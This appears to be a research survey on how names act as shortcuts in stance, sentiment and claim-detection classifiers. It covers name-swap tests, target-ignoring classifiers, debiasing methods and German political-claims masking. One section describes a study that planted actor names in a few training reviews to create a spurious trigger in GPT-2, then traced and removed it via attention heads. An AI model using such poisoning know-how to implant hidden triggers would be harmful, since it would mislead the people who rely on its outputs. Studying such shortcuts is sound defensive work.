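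Plisiecki and colleagues also retrained the model without the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the total. When they scored the names alone, the gap between the ruling coalition and the centrist Koalicja Obywatelska shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. Some influence may remain because Jarosław Kaczyński shares his surname with his twin brother Lech, and because these names appeared in the underlying language model's pre-training data. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) examines the same question for large language models.

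### Names from different countries in a stance model

*Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) contains the closest test of stance itself. The model labels the stance of comments toward policy proposals that participants posted on the Conference on the Future of Europe's online platform in 2021 and 2022. Because the target is a proposal, most names in the comments should be incidental. The researchers used NER to find names in English comments and replaced them with common names from 17 countries, making 50 random versions of each comment per country.

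Their main measure, Δ, is the change in the classifier's leaning towards "for":

Δ = [P("for") − P("against")] with the new name − [P("for") − P("against")] with the original name

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20 with the original name, and 0.59 and 0.21 with the new one. The difference falls from 0.40 to 0.38, so Δ is −2 percentage points. The published values must also be in percentage points, because a raw change of −1.82 would mean that nearly every comment swung from certain approval to certain rejection.

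| Origin of new names | Δ, men's names | Δ, women's names | Change in number of "for" predictions, men's names | Change in number of "against" predictions, men's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.55 | −0.46 | −3% | +13% |
| United States | −0.61 | −0.46 | −4% | +12% |
| India | −0.81 | −1.17 | −5% | +6% |
| Germany | −0.98 | −0.77 | −6% | +10% |
| Italy | −1.82 | −1.47 | −12% | +8% |
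| Morocco | −1.44 | −1.41 | −11% | +6% |

Even British names make the predictions less favourable, perhaps because a random name fits the comment less well than the original. The gap between British and Italian men's names, about 1.3 points, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of a name's origin than the full 1.82. The gap between men's and women's names is at most 0.36 points in any country.

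These average shifts are small, but they can change the label of a comment where the classifier gave two labels nearly equal scores. The last two columns don't show how often that happened, because a comment that moves from "for" to "against" cancels out one that moves the other way. British names lower Δ the least, yet they add the most "against" predictions. Barriere and Cifuentes call this surprising and don't explain it.

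The experiment shows that a name can affect a stance prediction even when its bearer has no political record. It doesn't measure the effect of a particular politician's record, which was Rieger and colleagues' concern. It also includes every comment with a detected name, so some swaps may have changed the meaning, such as when someone agrees with Keller.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Dogan, Altun and colleagues, 2021) kept the person but changed the form of the name, for example by writing "HC" or "Hillary Diane Clinton" for Hillary Clinton. This does not change a tweet's stance, but it changed some predictions. One model lost correct answers, while the other gained some and lost some. The number of trials was small. Unusual forms are also a problem for anonymisation, because NER may not recognise "HC" as a person.

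### Classifiers that ignore the target

A prediction can also stay the same when it should change. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SSR*, cite a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton's claim to transparency and asks about 30,000 deleted emails. A fine-tuned BERT classifier correctly answers "against" when the target is Clinton, but it gives the same answer when the target is atheism, which the tweet doesn't mention.

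In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) showed how common the problem is. They trained BERT classifiers on six English Twitter datasets, once with the tweet and its target and once with the tweet alone. The figures are macro-F1 scores, and the last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label.

| Dataset | Targets | Tweet alone | Tweet and target | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
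| WT–WT | Company mergers in health care | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.151 |
| SemEval 2016 | Clinton and four issues | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| M-T | Pairs of politicians | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.197 |
| RumourEval 2017 | Rumours | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.213 |
| RumourEval 2019 | Rumours | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.223 |
| Encryption | One debate | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.464 |

The encryption result is unsurprising, since a target that never varies carries no information. The WT–WT result is more striking because the classifier came close to the human score of 0.736 on a merger absent from its training data, even though its input did not specify which merger the question concerned.

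Training rarely penalises a classifier for ignoring the target, because the datasets seldom pair the same tweet with targets that require different stance labels. Such tweets make up 2% of WT–WT, 0.9% of M-T and none of the other four datasets. In WT–WT, a classifier can rely on words such as "approves" for support and "blocks" for opposition.

A classifier that isn't given the target can still use names in the tweet. If a tweet mentions "Hillary", the target is probably Clinton, and most tweets about Clinton in the SemEval data are against her. The high scores thus come partly from what the tweets say and partly from shortcuts, including names.

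### A dataset in which the target matters

Kaushal and colleagues then built a new dataset, tWT–WT, from the merger tweets. One of these tweets reports that analysts think the Aetna–Humana merger is still probable and the Anthem–Cigna merger unlikely. It supports the first and refutes the second, so no single answer can be right for both. To create more such cases, the researchers altered the targets in three ways:

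1. They added a negated version of each merger as a target. A tweet that supports the merger refutes its negation, and the reverse.
2. They paired tweets about one merger with a different merger and labelled the new pairs "unrelated".
3. They added negated targets for half of the "comment" pairs and three quarters of the "unrelated" pairs, with the labels unchanged, so that negation alone would not reveal the answer.

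The resulting dataset has 111,596 tweet-target pairs. The researchers trained new classifiers on it and again tested them on mergers that were not in the training data.

| Classifier | Health mergers, before | Health mergers, after | Entertainment merger, before | Entertainment merger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.720 | 0.264 | 0.347 | 0.163 |
| Tweet and target | 0.720 | 0.510 | 0.433 | 0.365 |
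| Random guessing | 0.230 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.205 |

The collapse in the first row follows from the design, because identical tweets now carry opposite labels. The second row is more informative, because BERT reaches only 0.510 even when it is given the target and trained on data that require using it. Part of the difficulty is artificial, though, since people seldom ask about the negation of a merger.

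Masking every name would make this failure worse. In the analysts' tweet, one unnamed merger would be described as probable and another as unlikely, with no way to tell which was the target. Consistent placeholders would solve the problem only if each company or person had the same label in the tweet and the target. Kaushal and colleagues did not test any form of masking.

### Discounting what the text alone predicts

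Instead of altering the data, Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, alter how the classifier reaches its answer. Their method, CRAB, has one branch that reads only the text, one that reads only the target and one that reads both. For each possible stance, the method adds up the three branches' scores. It then calculates what the total would have been if only the text had been available, with a learned constant in place of the other two scores, and subtracts this from the full result:

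adjusted score = log σ(text + target + both) − log σ(text + constants)

Here σ is the function that turned a total into a probability in logistic regression. The classifier chooses the stance with the highest adjusted score. Suppose it reads the Clinton tweet with atheism as the target. With invented scores, and with the target-only score and the constants set to zero, the calculation is:

| | "Against" | "Neither" |
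|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3 | 0 |
| Text and target together | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |
| log σ(total) | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| log σ(text only) | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| Adjusted score | −0.08 | 0.38 |

The ordinary total favours "against". The adjusted score favours "neither", because the case for "against" came entirely from the text.

Much of what a text says about stance is genuine evidence, so the researchers try to avoid subtracting all of it. They train the text-only branch to predict stance but to be bad at telling whether the text mentions the target and whether it takes any position on the target. They intend this branch to learn mainly shortcuts, so that the subtraction removes little else.

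CRAB was trained on the SemEval tweets and tested on the original test set and several harder ones from *SSR*. One harder set leaves out tweets with the words most strongly tied to a stance. The target in another is Donald Trump, who is not a target in the training data. In the "replaced" set, each tweet is paired with a target it doesn't mention, so the right answer is always "neither". The "negated" set reverses the targets.

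| Test set | BERT, tweet alone | BERT, tweet and target | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Without the strongest cue words | 50.8 | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| Trump | 11.4 | 28.1 | 40.8 |
| Replaced targets | 32.0 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| Negated targets | 17.6 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The stated measure is the mean of the F1 scores for "for" and "against", multiplied by 100. This measure can't apply to the replaced targets, because no pair in that set is labelled "for" or "against", so that row is useful only for ranking the methods.

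CRAB improves most where the usual cues are missing or the target is new, and its score on the original test does not drop. By contrast, LMH, a general debiasing method, reached 36.8 on Trump but fell to 64.9 on the original test. Most of CRAB's gain on Trump comes from the subtraction, which scores 37.2 without the two extra tasks. CRAB's score of 40.8 is still poor, and negated targets remain unsolved.

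CRAB also leaves one name shortcut in place, because it does not subtract what the target alone predicts. A classifier can do well by learning that tweets about Clinton are usually "against". Yuan and colleagues report that always giving the most common stance for each target scores about 67, close to BERT's 69.2.

Discounting what the text predicts would also be unsuitable for the German data on arms deliveries. These data have a single target, so the text contains all the evidence about stance, and the method would discard that evidence along with the names. Fake news researchers have used a narrower version, with a branch that takes only the names as input.

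### A separate test for people often in the news

*Author's Sentiment Prediction* (Bastan, Koupaee and colleagues, 2020) presents PerSenT, a dataset of 5,339 news articles, each labelled with the author's sentiment towards the main person in it. The researchers used different main people in the training and test data instead of swapping names, so a classifier gains nothing by memorising who gets favourable coverage. Four people were the subject of 827 articles, which the researchers put in a separate test set.

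BERT's macro-F1 was 0.48 on the standard test set and 0.42 on the test set with the four frequent names. Associations with these names from pre-training may contribute to the drop, but the articles in the second set also seem to be harder. Even when the researchers gave BERT the correct sentiment of every paragraph, it scored 0.82 on the standard set and 0.78 on the other. Replacing the four names with unfamiliar ones in the same articles would show whether the names contribute to the drop.

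### The same person as speaker and as subject

No one appears to have published a test that moves the same person from speaker to person spoken about and checks the stance prediction. The nearest evidence comes from work on who attacks or supports whom in the news.

Park, Pan and Joo (2021), in *Who Blames or Endorses Whom?*, collected 16,228 sentences that name at least two people, organisations or places. Crowd workers marked whether one was positive or negative towards the other, and in which direction. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared classifiers that saw different parts of the sentence:

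| Classifier | Sees the two names | Sees the rest of the sentence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, names only | Yes | No | 0.41 |
| Older network, masked text | No | Yes | 0.47 |
| Older network, both | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, masked text | No | Yes | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa with a question for each relation | No | Yes | 0.68 |

Names helped the older network, but RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did better than that network even without them. Park and colleagues did not test RoBERTa with the real names, so it is unclear whether the names would have helped it too.

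Masking also left the order of the two parties as a possible shortcut. When one party was negative towards the other, the critic came first in 3,163 sentences and second in 478. RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.72 for the usual order and 0.54 for the reverse. It may have learned to treat whoever comes first as the critic, although having fewer distinct examples of the reverse order would also make that order harder to classify.

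*Who Blames Whom in a Crisis?* (Liang, Nicol and Zhang, 2019) includes a simple rule that ties a role to a name. To decide who is blaming whom in an article, the rule looks up how often each party did the blaming in the training data and picks the one with the higher share. It will therefore be wrong whenever the party that usually does the blaming is the one being blamed.

Data for a direct test already exist. *RuSentNE-2023* (2023) describes Russian news texts with separate labels for who holds an attitude and who it is directed at. In one example, the Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi praises the late Dario Fo. The instructions in *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024) also distinguish the person quoted from the people mentioned in the quotation. Researchers could select people who appear in both roles and score each role separately.

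A test could also exchange two names within a sentence. "Keller accused Brandt of dragging the country into war by sending tanks" is against arms deliveries, and it remains so if Brandt accuses Keller. But if the stance target is Keller, the exchange turns Keller from the accuser into the accused, so the prediction should change. A logistic regression on single words can't distinguish the two versions because they contain the same words, and masking every name would make them identical for any classifier.

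## Film reviews with planted actor names: what happens inside the model

A swap test can show that a name changes a prediction, but with real politicians it is unclear how much of the change is justified. Baerbock did support arms deliveries, so some of her name's influence on a classifier may reflect legitimate knowledge of the speaker. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this problem by planting actors' names in film reviews and controlling how often each name appeared and with which label. The planted actor has no connection with the film, so any influence of the name is an error. The researchers then looked inside the model to find out how the name affects the prediction.

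### Planting the names

The reviews come from IMDB, a standard collection in which every review is labelled positive or negative. Eshuijs and colleagues used named-entity recognition (NER) to find actors' names and cut each review to two sentences around them. In a small part of the training data, they replaced the name with that of one of two arbitrarily chosen actors, keeping the gender the same. The "Good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "Bad" actor only in negative ones.

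The training set had 24,862 shortened reviews, half of them positive. In the main experiment, 72 of them (0.3%) contained a planted name. The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the full set to answer "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. They tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions, with the original name, the Good actor's name and the Bad actor's name. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over four trained classifiers, two with male actors and two with female ones.

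| True sentiment | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Average accuracy is 77% with the original names. It rises to 92% when the planted name fits the review's sentiment and falls to 44%, worse than guessing, when the link is reversed. A same-period test would show only the rise. If a classifier without names would also achieve roughly 77%, the earlier arithmetic puts the break-even point where 92 − 48*s* = 77. Removing the names would then improve accuracy once they mislead the classifier in more than about 31% of the reviews that contain them.

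Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the planted names appeared and how reliably they matched their labels. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier got every review with a misleading name wrong. A frequency of 0.1%, or about 25 reviews per name, still had a marked effect. At that frequency, even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews where it was misleading.

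These percentages don't apply directly to smaller collections. In the German training set of 1,364 sentences, 0.3% would be only four sentences. Eshuijs and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so the share and the number of reviews with a planted name rose together, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

### How a review affects the answer

GPT-2 splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. It updates these lists layer by layer with two kinds of component. An *attention head* updates a token's list by adding information from that token and every earlier one, in proportion to weights that it assigns and that add up to 1. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) works on one token's list at a time. Earlier research suggests that MLPs store facts, such as a person's attributes.

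The classifier computes its answer from the list for the last token of the prompt, which comes after the review. The review can therefore influence the answer only through attention heads.

A *logit* is the raw score the model gives a possible answer before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers measure a component's contribution by subtracting its effect on the "positive" logit from its effect on the "negative" logit. This *logit difference* is above zero if the component favours "negative".

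### Which heads carry the name

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews with the Bad actor's name and ran the model three times on each:

1. They ran the review as it was and recorded the logit difference.
2. They replaced the Bad actor with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens, and stored the output of every component.
3. They ran the original review again, but substituted the stored output for that of one component.

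If substituting a component's output makes "negative" less likely, that component was carrying some of the name's influence. The technique is called *path patching* because the researcher also chooses which later components receive the substituted output. This separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components.

Three attention heads had a notable direct effect on the predicted label, and no MLP did. The most important was head 2 in layer 11, the last of the smallest GPT-2's twelve layers, which are numbered from zero. The other two were in layer 10. The researchers call them *Label Heads* because their output directly favours one of the labels. The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names, and its output also favoured the label more strongly.

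A second round of patching traced the information the Label Heads were picking up, and this time the MLPs mattered, especially the one in the first layer. It therefore seems that the first MLP adds information about the actor to the model's representation of the name, and the Label Heads then carry it to the last token, where it shifts the answer.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the complete input. That is accurate about the information used, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the list for a name can reflect only the name and the words before it. In "Keller is wonderful here", the praise comes too late to change what the model has stored at "Keller". But the Label Heads act near the end of the computation, and the word "wonderful" can still affect the answer separately and outweigh the name.

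To test this route, the researchers ran reviews containing a random name but inserted the Bad actor's signal along this route alone. In positive reviews, the Bad actor's name had lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. The inserted signal lowered it to 72.1%, a little over half as much. In negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, the signal reproduced 69% of the gain. The rest of the name's effect must come through other routes.

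### Head-based Token Attribution

Path patching requires a second version of each text, so the researcher must already suspect the name. *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA) starts from the heads instead and traces their output back to individual tokens. It relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum:

head output = Σ *αᵢuᵢ*

Here *αᵢ* is the weight the head gives to token *i*, and *uᵢ* is what it would contribute if it gave that token all its weight. The logit difference of a sum is the sum of the logit differences, so each token has its own share:

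score of token *i* = *αᵢ* × LD(*uᵢ*)

where LD is the logit difference. The calculation for one head and one text goes as follows:

1. Read off the weight that the head gives to each token when it updates the last one.
2. Work out what the head would copy from each token, and convert this into a logit difference.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the token's score.
4. Rank the tokens by score.

With invented numbers, a head affected by a Bad actor called Keller might give:

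| Token | Weight | Logit difference at full weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| wonderful | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| here | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores add up to 1.6, so this head pushes the prediction towards "negative", and almost all of its output comes from the name. The weights alone would be a poor guide, because "is" has a larger weight than "wonderful" but contributes nothing, and because the weights don't show which label a token supports.

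A name that scores highly in many reviews is a likely shortcut. HTA can't establish that by itself, because "wonderful" might also score highly in many reviews, and it is real evidence of a positive opinion. Someone still has to read the list and decide which tokens are genuine evidence.

### Switching the heads off

Once researchers know which attention heads are responsible, they can switch those heads off without changing the text. When Eshuijs and colleagues did this, the planted names affected the predictions significantly less. The rest of the classification changed little, presumably because other heads carry most of the ordinary evidence of sentiment.

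Switching off a head is a broader intervention than the transplant because it also blocks what the head receives from later MLPs. The transplant covered only what passes from the first MLP through the Label Heads.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly traces shortcut behaviour on negated prompts to attention in the middle and later layers. Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy on these prompts, and the components involved were largely separate from those that produce correct answers on positive prompts.

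Such experiments can make a head's role look more specific than it is. Quirke (2026) studied heads that language models need for simple calculations in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In one model, restoring the normal output of a single head repaired 82% of the damage to performance on questions about adding clock times. Quirke then moved that output from an addition question into a subtraction question. The addition answer became more likely, but it became even more likely when the output came from another subtraction question. The head evidently carried general context rather than the instruction to add.

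The film-review experiment provides stronger evidence than removal alone, because transplanting the Bad actor's signal changed the answers. But the surrounding review stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that the Label Heads respond only to names, or that they would behave the same way in a very different text.

### From actors to politicians

The main lesson for political texts is that a model can learn a shortcut from few examples. A few dozen reviews among nearly 25,000 were enough, even when the link between name and label was imperfect. A politician who appears in a small fraction of the training sentences, usually with the same stance label, could plausibly affect a stance classifier in the same way.

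Switching off a head is harder to apply as a fix for politicians' names. All of a planted name's influence is spurious, so removing it can only help. But a politician's name also carries real information about what an ambiguous remark means, and switching off a head would remove that information along with the shortcut. The planted link also came entirely from the 72 reviews, whereas a language model may have associated a politician with a political camp long before fine-tuning. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* shows that the sentiment labels models assign already vary with the political alignment of the person named.

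The labels differ too. Sentiment in a film review is often a judgement of the actor or the film, while the German data record a position on a policy, which may belong to the person named or to that person's opponent. The shortened reviews also contain less evidence than a full article, so the name can have more influence on the prediction. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa read in both directions, so what they store at a name can already reflect the words after it, and the idea of a decision made too early may not apply to them.

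A test closer to stance classification would plant the names of invented politicians in sentences about arms deliveries, sometimes as speakers and sometimes as the people criticised. The researchers would control the link between name and stance, and the label would be stance rather than sentiment.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to look for. *UNMASK*, a procedure that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, looks for shortcuts that nobody has specified. It also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a pattern goes with a label in the data, and whether a trained model uses it. The procedure has five steps:

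1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in them and writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second language model checks the programs, and the procedure repairs faulty ones and removes duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The ten best remain.
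4. The procedure looks at texts where a pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that wrong label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the procedure counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

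The last step is an intervention, like a swap test, but it works for patterns with no obvious replacement. A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten texts and found that 94 had kept their correct label.

The researchers first applied the procedure to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT used nine of the ten selected patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Three of the patterns linked to "contradiction" show that the strength of a correlation reveals little about whether a model uses it. The odds ratio, which measures that strength, is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

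| Pattern | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative word in the second sentence | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.4 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.0 | Not shown | Not shown |

The second row is the most convincing because both models were trained on the same data and tested on the same rewritten sentences, but only BERT's predictions depended on the pattern. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks because only 27 rewritten pairs were usable. The estimated effect of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 points for negative words, which had 421 pairs, so a larger test might well have found that the models use this pattern too.

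On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns, six of which involved words for religious, racial or sexual groups. Rewriting comments to remove the names of ethnic, religious and racial groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 52 points, although the rewrites were meant to leave the correct label unchanged. This figure is an upper limit on the pattern's effect, because the rewrites often removed several patterns at once.

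The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely real evidence of toxicity, so a pattern can pass every test and still not be a shortcut. The intervention shows that a model uses a pattern, but a person has to judge whether the model should use it.

### Why the search found no people's names

None of the patterns the researchers report is a person's name. The closest are the group names in CivilComments and the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter. The house names appeared in a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, where the researchers looked only for correlations and had no model to test.

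They also searched IMDB, the source of the reviews with planted actors. All ten patterns were words of praise or criticism, and BERT appeared to use none of the eight that could be tested. However, the test only checks whether a prediction depends on a pattern when the rest of the evidence remains. A full positive review usually contains plenty of other praise, so it is still positive after one kind of word is removed, and the prediction hardly changes even if BERT uses words such as "excellent".

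Actors' names may still have an influence even though they are absent from the patterns GPT-4o proposed. GPT-4o was told to look for patterns that occur in at least a few of the 40 examples in a batch. A name that appears in 0.3% of reviews would occur twice or more in only about one batch in 150, so it would almost never meet that requirement. Yet that frequency was enough to mislead GPT-2 badly. Anyone looking for names in political data would do better to list them with NER and start at the third step.

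*UNMASK* also offers an alternative to replacing names. Its true-or-false programs sort the training texts into groups by pattern and label, and the researchers then retrain only the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of texts from each group. On CivilComments, they scored the toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic groups separately. BERT's lowest score among these rose from 59% to 72%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

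For the fictional Minister A, the four groups would be "for" and "against" sentences, each with and without the name. With 90 "for" sentences and 10 "against", balancing would leave only 10 in each group. If the minister had never spoken or appeared on the "against" side, one group would be empty and balancing would be impossible.

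## German debates on immigration and nuclear power: masking the people who make claims

In *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection*, Dayanik and Padó (2020) compared masking, which changes the text a classifier sees, with leaving the text alone and changing the training. They used German newspaper articles about immigration. Their classifiers find the sentences in which someone makes a political demand, but don't predict stance (who is for the demand and who is against it), which is the next step.

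A name can be a shortcut here too, but it can't mislead in quite the same way. If a minister is often quoted making demands, the minister's name is evidence that a sentence contains a demand, whichever side the minister is on. If Minister A changed position, the name would still be evidence of a demand, even though it would now be evidence for the wrong stance.

### Finding demands in newspaper articles

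Dayanik and Padó use *claim* for a statement in which somebody endorses or rejects a specific future action, as in "Angela Merkel called for swift tax cuts". (In the data on arms deliveries, the word meant a position stated without a reason.) The person or group making the claim is the *actor*.

Political scientists collect claims to build *discourse networks*, diagrams that link each actor to the demands they support or oppose. *Automatic Analysis of Political Debates and Manifestos* (Ceron, Barić and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into finding the claims, finding the actors, sorting both into standard categories and deciding who supports what. If the classifier misses a claim in the first step, that claim never reaches the later steps, including the stance step.

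The data are 959 articles from the left-wing daily *taz* on the German immigration debate of 2015. They contain 1,841 claims, averaging 20 tokens each. The actor appears inside the claim in 879 cases and elsewhere in the article in the rest.

Dayanik and Padó fine-tuned a version of BERT, pre-trained only on German text, to detect whether a sentence contains a claim. They tested this classifier with ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had been the test set once, so the training and test data came from the same period.

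### Actors who appear once

Dayanik and Padó grouped the 879 claims by how often the actor occurs in the data. They compared only recall across the groups, because precision can't be calculated for each one. The classifier doesn't identify actors, so its false positives can't be assigned to a group.

| | Actor occurs once | 2–3 times | More than 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 85 | 70 | 31 |
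| Number of claims | 122 | 226 | 531 |
| Recall without masking | 74.5% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

(The first column looks odd, since 85 people who make one claim each can't make 122. The frequencies may count something else, such as articles.)

They call this pattern *frequency bias* and attribute it to the names. If an actor makes many claims in the training data, the classifier learns to treat that actor's name as a sign of a claim. A study based on its output would then capture the claims of ministers and party spokespeople more completely than those of a local pastor, and so overstate the prominence of people who are already prominent.

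The bias adds to an advantage that frequent actors already have. Suppose a minister's demand appears in three sentences and a pastor's in one, and the classifier finds or misses each sentence independently. With the recall figures in the table, the probability that it finds the demand at least once is 1 − 0.22³, or 99%, for the minister and 74.5% for the pastor. Lowering the minister's recall to 74.5% would barely help, because the classifier would still find the minister's demand 98% of the time. Raising recall for rare actors therefore matters much more for a discourse network than closing the gap.

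A classifier can miss some claims and still capture much of a debate, because claims are often repeated. In 2020, a group at the University of Stuttgart found that a classifier's suggestions were enough to recover the whole core of a discourse network, once people had identified the actors and removed the false alarms. People who appear rarely, such as the pastor, are unlikely to be in that core.

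The evidence for frequency bias is weaker than the explanation implies. The gap of 3.5 percentage points amounts to about four of the 122 claims, and its standard error is about 4.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Rare and frequent actors may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their names. A pastor's appeal may be worded differently from a minister's announcement. Dayanik (2022) went on to write a doctoral dissertation in Stuttgart, and in the same year Dayanik, Vu and Padó (2022), in *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes*, criticised simple comparisons between groups for this reason. They recommend a regression that predicts the system's performance from the suspected cause and its rivals together. For the claims, it might take this form:

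P(claim found) = σ(*α*₁ × actor's frequency + *α*₂ × length of claim + …)

If *α*₁ stayed clearly above zero with the other terms included, the case for frequency bias would be much stronger. The 2022 paper applies the method to emotion and to working out whom a pronoun refers to, but not to political claims.

### Masking names and pronouns

The first remedy masks names. The second also masks personal pronouns with the same placeholder, so "Keller said she would build more flats" becomes "[PERSON] said [PERSON] would build more flats".

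A pronoun identifies a person less precisely than a name does, but "she" still rules out the men. Barić, Padó and Papay (2024) note in *Actor Identification in Discourse* that the speaker mentioned next to a claim is often only a pronoun, as in "He proposed that". Masking both names and pronouns gives the classifier the same pattern for "Keller called for" and "she called for", and Dayanik and Padó suspect that this consistency helps.

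Masking also makes some sentences nonsensical. German nouns have grammatical gender, so *er* ("he") can refer to a plan as well as a man, and masking every personal pronoun wrongly marks some references to things as references to people.

A small model from the software library spaCy found the names. It had an F1 score of 83.0 on a standard German benchmark. The model Rieger and colleagues used for name shuffling scored about 92. Many names must therefore have stayed in the text. Parties and offices also stayed, because the program masked only people.

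### Training against the actor's frequency

The third remedy, *adversarial training*, keeps the names but is meant to stop the classifier from using the frequency information they carry. CRAB, which discounts what a text alone predicts, uses a similar technique in its text-only branch.

The model has three parts. A shared part turns the sentence into numbers, a second part uses these numbers to decide whether the sentence contains a claim, and a third, the adversary, uses them to guess how frequent the actor is. Training adjusts the parts as follows:

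claim part: *θ*_c ← *θ*_c − *η* × ∂*J*_c/∂*θ*_c

adversary: *θ*_fr ← *θ*_fr − *η* × ∂*J*_fr/∂*θ*_fr

shared part: *θ*_f ← *θ*_f − *η* × (∂*J*_c/∂*θ*_f − *λ* × ∂*J*_fr/∂*θ*_f)

Here *θ* stands for the internal numbers of one part of the model, *η* for the step size, *J*_c for the error in detecting claims and *J*_fr for the error in guessing frequency. Each fraction is the rate at which an error grows as one of those internal numbers increases. The first two lines subtract these rates to reduce the errors. In the third line, the minus sign inside the brackets reverses the adversary's influence, so the shared part moves towards representations that help detect claims and make frequency hard to guess.

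The factor *λ* controls the balance between these aims, and Dayanik and Padó set it to 1. Suppose that, for one number in the shared part, the rate is 0.5 for the claim error and 0.2 for the frequency error. The number then goes down by 0.3*η* instead of 0.5*η*, so the model improves at finding claims more slowly. If the rate for the frequency error were 0.8, the number would go up by 0.3*η* and the model would get worse at finding claims. This can happen when the same wording helps with both tasks, as a word like "minister" probably does.

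### Giving rare actors more weight

The last remedy multiplies the error on each training sentence by a weight. The weight is 0.5 for a claim by a rare actor, 0.3 for the middle group, 0.2 for a frequent actor and 0.1 for a sentence without a claim. Missing a rare actor's claim therefore counts two and a half times as much as missing a frequent actor's. Unlike the group balancing in *UNMASK*, this method discards no sentences.

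Across the 879 claims, frequent actors still have a larger total weight (531 × 0.2 ≈ 106) than rare ones (122 × 0.5 = 61).

### Results on the immigration articles

Dayanik and Padó measure overall performance by F2, a relative of F1 that puts more emphasis on recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

They chose it because they expect people to check the output. A checker can delete a false alarm in seconds, but finding a missed claim means reading the whole article. In the table, the first three columns of figures cover all 1,841 claims, and the last three cover only the 879 with an actor inside the claim. All figures are percentages.

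| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F2 | Recall, rare actors | Recall, middle group | Recall, frequent actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 40.1 | 74.7 | 63.7 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Names masked | 39.3 | 75.6 | 63.8 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Names and pronouns masked | 39.8 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.2 |
| Adversarial | 45.5 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 77.1 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Reweighted | 42.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 72.1 | 79.2 | 76.3 |

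Masking did not noticeably reduce overall performance. The unmasked classifier and the two masked ones have F2 scores within half a point of each other, and the differences are not statistically significant. Replacing names at random in the German arms data did no clear harm either.

With names masked, the classifier found about seven more of the 122 claims by rare actors, and about eight more with pronouns masked as well. The strength of this evidence depends on how many claims the masked classifier lost, which Dayanik and Padó don't report. If it found seven new claims and lost none, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If it found twelve and lost five, the net gain would be the same, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time.

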